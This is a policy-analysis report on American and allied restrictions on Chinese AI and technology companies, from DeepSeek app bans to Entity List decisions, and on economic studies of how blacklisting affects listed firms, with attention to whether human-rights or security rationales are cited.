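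| June | Berlin's data protection commissioner | Report to Apple and Google asking them to review the app as illegal content | Data protection |
| July | Czechia | Ban in state administration | Security |

The reason for a restriction largely determined whom it affected. Data protection authorities regulate how any company handles residents' data, so they could restrict DeepSeek's app for all users. Security officials mostly banned it from government devices, as they had restricted government use of Hikvision's cameras.

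South Korea restricted DeepSeek on both data-protection and security grounds, which allows a comparison within one country. Its privacy commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in late April. It could not resolve the ministries' security concerns in the same way, because a Chinese company cannot exempt itself from Chinese law. A data-protection restriction can end when the company complies, much as Sandvine's human-rights listing did.

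However, compliance depends on the company accepting the regulator's authority. DeepSeek told the Italian authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator called the reply completely insufficient and issued its order. In May, the Berlin commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to meet European rules on sending data to China or withdraw its app. When it did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google. Neither company is known to have removed it in Germany as a result.

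Complaints about content came closest to a human-rights reason, since they concerned Chinese censorship. Taiwan's cabinet cited censorship as well as security, and in November 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau warned that five Chinese AI apps gave biased answers about Taiwan's status. In September 2025, a US government testing centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. But no government in the table seems to have relied on content alone.

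Governments may have acted quickly because deleting a free app costs a ministry almost nothing, whereas replacing Huawei's equipment cost operators billions. The speed of these measures is therefore weak evidence that security and privacy persuade allies better than human rights did in the Xinjiang cases. The restrictions were also narrow. A ban based on data flows has little relevance to someone who runs DeepSeek's downloaded weights on a European or American server, where no data need reach China. An objection that DeepSeek helps the Chinese army would apply to the weights as much as to the app.

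### Alibaba and Baidu on the Pentagon's list

On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon published a Section 1260H list that included Alibaba, whose cloud division is one of China's largest, and Baidu, which makes the Ernie models. The list also included the robot maker Unitree, according to *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* (Stan, 2026). Alibaba denied military ties and threatened legal action, according to *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (Tech Times, 2026). If it sues, it can ask for the ordinary court review that helped WuXi AppTec.

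Losing Pentagon contracts matters little to companies that earn most of their money in China. Liu (2026), in *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*, reported that the companies were more worried about their reputation and tougher sanctions later. American investors hold shares in both companies and could not buy more if the Treasury added the companies to its investment list.

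The US government could have accused Alibaba of human-rights abuse much earlier. In December 2020 the New York Times and the surveillance-industry publication IPVM reported that Alibaba's cloud division had described software that could pick out Uyghur faces. Alibaba said the feature was only a test and no customer had used it. A year later the Treasury cited a similar capability as its reason for putting SenseTime on the investment list, but it took no action against Alibaba.

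In January 2021 the outgoing Trump administration considered adding Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu to the ban on American investment in companies tied to China's military, but reportedly dropped the idea after the Treasury objected. Alibaba avoided both human-rights and national-security restrictions for years, probably because so many Americans owned its shares.

### The listings that Commerce held back

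Later in June 2026, Reuters reported that in 2025 an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. Commerce had not published the listings because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. At least 75 of the Chinese companies made advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models, according to *美国暂缓将DeepSeek及百余家公司列入贸易黑名单* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Philip Luck of CSIS told Reuters that no one had been added to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

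The account of the delayed blacklisting rests on anonymous sources, but BIS did not deny it. Qi's *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (2026) reports the bureau's reply that it regularly uses the Entity List and many other tools. One source said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had been trying to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025. The Chinese foreign ministry repeated its complaint that Washington stretches the concept of national security. Experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) welcomed the delay as a positive signal.

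Entity List procedure makes such a delay easy because the committee's vote to add a company has no effect on exporters until Commerce publishes a rule. If the department wants to protect trade talks, it can leave the rule unpublished without explaining itself to Congress or the public.

The Pentagon kept CXMT on its own list that same month. Officials at both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department considered the company a security risk, but Commerce did not add it to the Entity List. The Pentagon had a legal duty to publish its list, whereas an Entity listing would have cut CXMT off from American equipment and probably provoked Beijing far more. The legal duty and the harsher effects of an Entity listing may both explain why only the Pentagon acted, but the security concern cannot, since both departments shared it.

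In 2022 the Biden administration considered freezing Hikvision's assets over human-rights abuses in Xinjiang, but it similarly dropped the idea. Neither human rights nor national security seems to be a sufficient rationale when the target is important to Beijing and the restriction is severe.

### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

The dispute over subsidiaries is the clearest example of Washington trading away an export control. The affiliates rule of September 2025 extended listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones. *Out of Control*, Teter's legal comment on American export rules, estimates that this added tens of thousands of companies. China responded in October with much wider controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, cars and weapons. Trump met Xi Jinping, China's leader, in South Korea at the end of that month, and both governments then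 suspended their new measures for a year, when the American rule had been in force for about six weeks.

The American rule had already caused trouble for the Netherlands. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the US Entity List. Dutch court records show that American officials had told the Dutch government that replacing Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would help the company win an exemption. On September 30 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing the risk that technology and production would leave Europe. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers ran short of simple chips. The Dutch suspended their order in November. An American rule can thus draw in an ally that never endorsed it and expose that ally to Chinese retaliation.

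Teter, like other critics, sees the deal as a sign that the security reason was a pretext, and also considers the rule badly aimed. It would cover a company if a British owner held half of it and fifty listed companies shared the other half, although none of the fifty could control it. But a company 49 percent owned by a single listed company would not be covered, although that owner might easily divert goods through it.

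The point about aim is persuasive, but the argument from the trade is less convincing. American defence manufacturers need rare earths, so an official could honestly conclude that regaining access to them would help national security more than restricting subsidiaries would. Governments also trade away real security measures in arms-control treaties. The suspension is stronger evidence that the rule was not essential than that the security reason was a pretence.

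The truce has held through a series of temporary extensions. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the suspension for only two months and gave no reason, though DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the trade talks. China kept its own measures suspended for exactly the same two months. These covered 16 American entities on its export control list, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and 11 on its Unreliable Entity List. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry tied the second extension to talks held in New York and Washington that September.

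The deal to suspend the affiliates rule doesn't show which rationale is more durable politically, because the suspension benefited companies listed on both grounds. The rule had covered subsidiaries of Hikvision and iFlytek, which Commerce listed over Xinjiang, as well as subsidiaries of companies listed for security reasons. Neither government is known to have traded away the existing listing of a major Chinese AI company. Commerce removed one Chinese entity from the list at around the same time, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单”* (2025), but it appears to have been a unit of Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of components.

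Diplomacy can lead the US to lift security listings, and officials sometimes admit it. In the same January 2025 notice as the Zhipu listings, Commerce removed three Indian nuclear bodies from the Entity List. It wrote that the removals would support cooperation on energy and critical minerals and follow through on a commitment by the two countries' leaders. All the departments on the committee must have agreed. India is a US partner, however, and Washington has offered no Chinese AI company comparable relief.

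### Megaspeed and an Alibaba subsidiary

The freeze on new listings ended in November 2026. On November 23 Commerce announced that it was listing Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought large quantities of Nvidia's AI chips, and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

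New evidence alone does not explain when Commerce listed Megaspeed. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, but Commerce did not list it for another 17 months. Then Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang briefly lost his job in a scandal over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. According to *US Blacklists Megaspeed Over AI Chip Diversion and Security Concerns* (Pereira 2026), Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed Commerce for the delay. The listing came hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. Domestic embarrassment seems to have made it harder for Commerce to do nothing than to list the company.

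The targets were also easier to blacklist than DeepSeek because all seven are outside China and are accused of evading American rules, and other governments may want to investigate such evasion too. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he did not want companies to use his country to circumvent American controls. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law, but it has not adopted the American accusation. Wong said the authorities had earlier found no basis for prosecuting the company's former chief executive, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

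One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS did not mention Alibaba in its rule. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to use all legal avenues. Its legal options are much narrower here than against the Pentagon, because a court reviewing the Entity listing would not examine the evidence and a company can hardly prove that it poses no risk.

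The listing's practical effect is also in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noted that Commerce had left out the footnote that extends a listing to certain foreign-made goods. A BIS spokesman replied that selling any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever the chip was made.

In a broader measure a week earlier, BIS restricted chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under American arms embargoes. It also required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The limits on remote computing exempt commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, because BIS considers them less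 of a security threat.

This approach doesn't require officials to accuse any particular company. The remote-access rule applies to DeepSeek because its headquarters are in China, whether or not Commerce publishes the listing it held back. The truce therefore gives Chinese AI developers less relief than the frozen list suggests.

### Whether human-rights reasons have faded

The Commerce Department has cited human rights in very few Entity List additions since the start of 2025. The tally below is approximate because official counts differ in how they treat addresses and aliases.

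| Entity List additions | Number | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| January 6, 2025 (Biden) | 13 | Mostly support for China's military; Pakistan's missile programme; one human-rights case |
| January 16, 2025 (Biden) | 27 | Military AI, chipmaking, supply to Chinese police and risk of diversion to Huawei |
| March 2025 (Trump) | About 80 | Military computing, hypersonic weapons, pilot training, Iranian drones, nuclear and missile programmes |
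| September 2025 (Trump) | 32 | Mainly military and chip procurement, and supply to Iran |
| October 2025 (Trump) | About 30 | Mainly diversion of American parts to Iran and its allies |
| November 2026 (Trump) | 7 | Risk of AI chip diversion |

The US Commerce Department cited human rights when it added Mytel, a Burmese mobile operator, to the Entity List, accusing it of helping the junta track people. Since Trump returned to office, Commerce has added roughly 150 entities and is not known to have cited human rights for any of them. In October 2019, during Trump's first term, it listed 28 entities in one day over human-rights abuses in Xinjiang.

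In 2019, Commerce treated sales to Chinese police as a human-rights offence. Such sales are now cited alongside a security concern. In its summary of the January 2025 listings, the law firm Thompson Hine mentions companies that supply Chinese public-security users and also pose a risk of diversion to Huawei.

Sanctions on individuals show a similar decline. According to the *US Global Magnitsky Sanctions Report 2025* (2026), by the campaign group Human Rights First, the administration sanctioned only six targets under the Global Magnitsky programme in its first year. The group calls 2025 the lowest year on record for this programme and a related visa ban combined. Three of the six were a Brazilian Supreme Court judge, the judge's wife and a holding company. The judge had overseen the prosecution of Trump's ally Jair Bolsonaro. The administration later lifted the sanctions on all three. It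 also lifted sanctions on a Hungarian minister and a former president of Paraguay, both prominent conservatives, without giving Congress the required notice.

The United States still acts on human-rights grounds. In March 2025 the State Department sanctioned six mainland and Hong Kong officials over the repression of activists, including some living in the United States. It also restricted visas for Thai officials who helped deport Uyghurs to China. Trump renewed the finding on repression that underlies the Treasury's investment ban, and the older Xinjiang listings remain in force. But the new measures targeted officials, and none restricted an AI company.

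The change in administration explains only part of the shift from human-rights to military reasons. Biden's Commerce Department cited a military reason for restricting Zhipu in the same month that it accused Mytel of enabling human-rights abuses, so it was still willing to use both. The targets had also changed from facial-recognition companies, which sold directly to police forces in Xinjiang, to language-model developers, most of whose customers are programmers, students and offices. A human-rights case against a model developer would have to rest on censorship or on sales to the security services, and officials seem to have found the military argument easier to make.

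### Funding, chips and foreign users

MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that Commerce's decision to put Zhipu on the Entity List would damage business confidence and foreign partnerships. State-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu still put about 1.8 billion yuan into the company in March 2025. On January 8, 2026, less than a year after the Entity List decision, Zhipu went public in Hong Kong and raised about HK$4.3 billion.

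MiniMax, which was not on the Entity List, went public in Hong Kong the next day and raised about HK$4.8 billion. Its shares doubled on their first day, while Zhipu's rose 13 percent. Zhipu's place on the Entity List may account for some of that gap, but investors may also have preferred MiniMax's consumer apps, which earned most of its revenue abroad, to Zhipu's contracts with Chinese institutions. Zhipu's shares rose to several times their offer price in February. Megvii and Yitu, which Commerce had put on the Entity List over Xinjiang, never managed to go public. Zhipu's success probably owes more to the AI boom than to the milder accusation against it, because investors were much keener on language models in 2026 than they had been on money-losing camera software in 2021.

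Zhipu's place on the Entity List reduced its access to chips. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Alibaba, which was not on the list, could hope to qualify, but Zhipu faced a presumption of denial. The practical difference may have been small, because Beijing discouraged purchases of American chips. In January 2026 Zhipu released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei processors.

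Despite its place on the list, Inspur's main publicly traded company reported revenue of about 80 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, roughly 90 percent more than a year earlier. Chinese internet companies were buying servers as fast as they could. Inspur may have been using chips it had stockpiled, so sales in those months are weak evidence of its access to chips in later years.

The Commerce Department never published an Entity List designation for DeepSeek, but the company still faced the countrywide chip controls. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026.

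DeepSeek's foreign users are concentrated where American rivals are weak. Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, estimated in January 2026 that the company had 89 percent of the chatbot market in China, 56 percent in Belarus and 43 percent in Russia, but little in North America and most of Europe. The bans cannot explain much of this pattern, because most of them covered only government devices and the leading American chatbots are not officially available in China, Belarus or Russia.

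American limits on renting advanced processors abroad seem to have hurt Alibaba more than either blacklist. ChinaTechNews reported that in November the company expected its AI revenue growth to slow in 2027 and recover by 2028. Alibaba was counting on its own chips to soften the effect of the limits. They apply to Alibaba because it is Chinese, so they would remain even if it won its case against the Pentagon and had Apex removed from the Entity List.

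## Effects of listing measured across many firms

Hikvision, iFlytek and Inspur grew after Commerce put them on the Entity List, but that doesn't show how much they would have sold without the listing. Economists have tried to estimate this by comparing many listed Chinese companies with similar unlisted ones. None of these studies is known to separate listings by stated reason. Most notices cite China's military modernisation, so their averages mainly describe security listings.

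### Revenue, jobs and assets

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. Researchers measure how much an outcome such as revenue changed at listed companies and subtract the change at unlisted companies over the same years. If listed companies grew 10 percent and unlisted ones grew 30 percent, the estimated effect is a loss of 20 percentage points, even though the listed companies got bigger. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the listing. Researchers check this by comparing the two groups' trends before the listing.

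Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) wrote the broadest study of company finances, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. They compared 149 listed companies with a pool of 115,333 unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. Because Commerce listed companies in different years, they compared each year's newly listed companies only with those still unlisted. Otherwise, companies still shrinking because of an earlier listing could have served as the benchmark for later ones.

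| Outcome | Average effect over the five years after listing |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets, such as patents and licences | −61% |
| Revenue | −58% |
| Cash | −51% |
| Cost of goods sold | −44% |
| Total assets | −36% |
| Employees | −33% |
| Profit, solvency ratio, current ratio | No significant effect |

*Estimates from Albertson and colleagues.*

The estimated revenue loss grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth, though only companies listed before 2020 had a fifth year to measure. The researchers worked in logarithms, and if they reported the log changes as percentages without converting them, the actual average fall in revenue is about 44 percent.

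The sample probably leaves out some of the worst-hit companies. The researchers found financial data for 660 of 1,227 listed companies but could use only 149, partly because they required three years of accounts after the listing. Companies that collapsed within a year or two are therefore missing, which may be why solvency looks unaffected. If unlisted Chinese rivals took over a listed company's orders, however, their growth would make the listed company's loss look bigger than it was.

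The largest AI and surveillance companies are also poorly represented. The listed companies in the sample had average revenue of about 700 million yuan before listing, compared with tens of billions for Hikvision. A single company of Hikvision's size would make revenues vary much more than they do in the paper, so the sample either leaves out such companies or caps their figures.

### Share prices and American sellers

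Researchers who study share prices use a different method, the event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the wider market, then treat any departure from that pattern around an announcement as the announcement's effect.

*Estimating the Boundaries of Economic Coercion in the US-China Relationship* (Kalyanpur, Newman and Zhang, 2021) examined President Trump's August 2020 orders against TikTok and WeChat, which cited national security. The targeted firms did more than 20 percent worse than expected, but other Chinese companies on American exchanges suffered no significant loss. A later version, *Financial Sanction Spillovers and Firm Interdependence* (Crippa, Kalyanpur and Newman, 2025), concentrates on WeChat's owner, Tencent, and concludes that the harm spread to other Chinese companies. The reversal suggests that estimates of wider effects depend heavily on which companies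 researchers examine and how.

The orders banned transactions with the apps, so these results don't carry over directly to the Treasury's investment ban. That ban is hard to study statistically because it covers so few companies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counted 68 as of early 2023 (*Sanctions by the Numbers*, 2023).

Evidence on the American side is more consistent. In the New York Fed paper *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) matched three Commerce lists, including the Entity List, with data on which companies supply which. When Commerce listed a Chinese company, the shares of its American suppliers fell 2.5 percent relative to their expected return, an average loss of $857 million per supplier and $130 billion in total. Allen (2021), in *Do Targeted Trade Sanctions Against Chinese Technology Companies Affect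 US Firms?*, found a similar drop of 2.2 percent, with larger losses for suppliers that had closer ties to the listed companies. In *Navigating Geopolitical Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli found that mutual funds holding the suppliers' shares had lower and more volatile returns.

The suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment also fell, and banks tightened lending to them. The suppliers did not find replacement customers at home or in friendly countries within three years. They also became more likely to drop unlisted Chinese customers, probably because they feared that those customers would pass goods on to listed companies. A listing can therefore change behaviour that the law doesn't restrict, even if the reason given in the notice persuades no one.

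### Research spending and patents

Studies differ on whether listing increases or reduces innovation. The most detailed, the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), tracks about 28,000 Chinese companies with patents, 182 of them listed, from 2006 to 2021. Listed companies filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than comparable unlisted ones, and 14.0 percent fewer after adjusting for quality, measured by how often later patents cited them.

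The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed companies without such partners filed more patents than before. Overall, listed companies worked less with American inventors and, to a smaller extent, with Europeans, and more with inventors in richer Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea.

Two studies of publicly traded Chinese companies found that listing increased research. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, estimate that listing raised manufacturers' research intensity by 16.58 percent in the following year, partly through government subsidies. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* reports increases in both research spending and patent applications between 2017 and 2022. But Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched listed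 with unlisted companies between 2015 and 2022 and found no increase in research spending or intensity.

Research intensity can be misleading because it is usually research spending divided by revenue. If a company's revenue falls 14 percent and its research budget stays the same, its intensity rises by about 16 percent. The increase that Hu and colleagues found could therefore reflect falling revenue as much as new research, although the subsidies suggest that some of it is real.

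Timing may explain some of the disagreement. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, used data from 2010 to 2017 and found that the controls reduced innovation in the short run but later pushed companies to innovate for themselves.

The strongest evidence that restrictions stimulate innovation comes from a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of certain products with military uses. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues compared these products with others that officials had narrowly left out of the rule. Affected Chinese companies raised research spending by 49.1 percent and patenting by 41.3 percent. The rule restricted goods without publicly accusing their buyers, so the study shows how companies respond to losing supplies without the stigma of a blacklist. That stigma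 might partly explain why the World Bank's result differs, but the products and period were different too.

### Whether state support makes up for the loss

Some argue that listing weakens companies, and others that subsidies and domestic orders replace what they lose. There is evidence of replacement. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed companies formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and that their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, sold them more chipmaking machines until the Dutch government restricted its exports. Sanctions on Russia offer a precedent for state support. Albertson and colleagues review studies in which some sanctioned Russian companies increased their revenue, and others that attribute such results to government subsidies, contracts and loans.

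But help of this kind seems to keep companies alive without restoring their size. Albertson and colleagues found that the revenue gap between listed and unlisted companies widened for five years, whereas it would have closed if the help had fully offset the harm. The evidence that listing weakens companies is therefore stronger for the typical listed company than for national champions, which the sample hardly covers and which Beijing has more reason to rescue. Cao and colleagues also found that the most innovative tenth of companies in each industry lost fewer patents overall.

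China as a whole probably loses less than the listed companies do, since some of their lost orders and all of their new domestic purchases go to other Chinese companies. This may not matter to a government that wants to punish one company for its conduct, but it matters much more to one that wants to slow China's technological progress, which is the usual aim of a security listing.

### How a stated reason could change the effect

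The stated reason for a listing can affect companies differently even under the same licence rule, if it changes how other people, most obviously customers, treat them. An Entity listing restricts what a company can buy, so it is odd that revenue falls so much. Albertson and colleagues suggest that the company's products get worse without American parts, that it can't make enough to fill its orders, or that customers see the listing as a warning. The stated reason would matter much only in the last case, and their data can't distinguish between the three.

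Universities might avoid companies accused of repression more or less than those accused of military ties, and some institutions may ignore the reason for a listing. According to The Wire China's *Making Sense of Sanctions* (2022), officials connected with at least one research funding agency proposed using the Entity List to judge how risky researchers' foreign affiliations are. If an agency only checks whether a name is on the list, the stated reason for the listing makes no difference.

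Ethical investors are easier to study because an Entity listing doesn't stop anyone from buying a company's shares. CNAS counted at least 74 companies in early 2023 that issued shares and were on the Entity List but not under the Treasury's investment ban. If foreign funds sold shares in the companies listed for human-rights reasons faster than shares in those listed for military reasons, and the two groups' profits had changed by similar amounts, the human-rights accusation would be a likely cause.

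The stated reason for a listing might also affect support from Beijing. Hu and colleagues found that listing had a stronger effect on research at state-owned companies. Military accusations may more often involve companies that the state already owns or considers strategic, which would receive more help whatever the stated reason. Beijing might also protect companies accused over Xinjiang to defend its policy there. No known study has compared the subsidies that the two groups receive.

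Suppliers and lenders may be more willing to wait for a company that can get off the list by ending a contract, as Sandvine did, than for one listed because of who owns it. This is hard to measure because removals are rare. Albertson and colleagues continue to count removed companies as listed, to capture the lasting stigma.

### A study that would separate the reason from the tool

Researchers could begin with the dataset that accompanies CNAS's *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026), which covers Entity List additions from 2017 to 2025 and gives reasons taken from the Federal Register notices. A company can have more than one reason, which is necessary because some notices combine them. In December 2021, for example, Commerce listed 25 Chinese companies over technologies for "military applications and human rights abuses", according to Wiley's law-firm alert *Treasury, Commerce Target Dozens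 of Chinese Companies Over Surveillance, National Security Concerns*. Two people should independently code each company's paragraph in the notices, without knowing how the company later performed, and put mixed cases in a separate group.

The researchers would keep only listings with the same licence terms, since Commerce sometimes gives harsher terms to one group. They would stop following a company once the Treasury or the Pentagon also listed it. They would match each listed company with unlisted ones in the same sector that had a similar size and a similar dependence on American parts before the listing. Customs records or supplier databases could show that dependence.

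An example with invented numbers shows why the last match matters. In it, Commerce has listed 200 companies, half over human rights and half over security.

| Dependence on US parts | Stated reason | Listed companies | Their revenue change | Change at matched unlisted companies | Effect of listing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Human rights | 80 | +5% | +20% | −15 |
| Low | Security | 20 | +10% | +20% | −10 |
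| High | Human rights | 20 | −15% | +30% | −45 |
| High | Security | 80 | −10% | +30% | −40 |

*Invented numbers.*

Among companies with the same dependence on American parts, the effect of human-rights listings is 5 points more negative than that of security listings. The average effect is nevertheless more negative for security listings (−34 points, compared with −21 for human-rights listings) because most of the security-listed companies relied heavily on American parts.

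Finding such a gap in real data would be difficult. Suppose, again for illustration, that the effect of listing typically varies by 50 points from one company to another. With 20 companies listed for one reason and 80 for the other, the standard error (typical random error) of the gap is 50 × √(1/20 + 1/80), or 12.5 points. Averaging the low- and high-dependence groups reduces this error to about 9 points, still larger than the 5-point gap. Detecting the gap reliably would take around 4,900 listed companies, about four times the number of Chinese entities on the whole list.

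Researchers have few new cases to study because Commerce froze new listings for about a year and now rarely cites human rights. They would do better to look at outcomes that the licence rule should barely affect, such as foreign funds' shareholdings or joint patents with European inventors. Even a modest difference between the effects of human-rights and national-security listings would be easier to see there.
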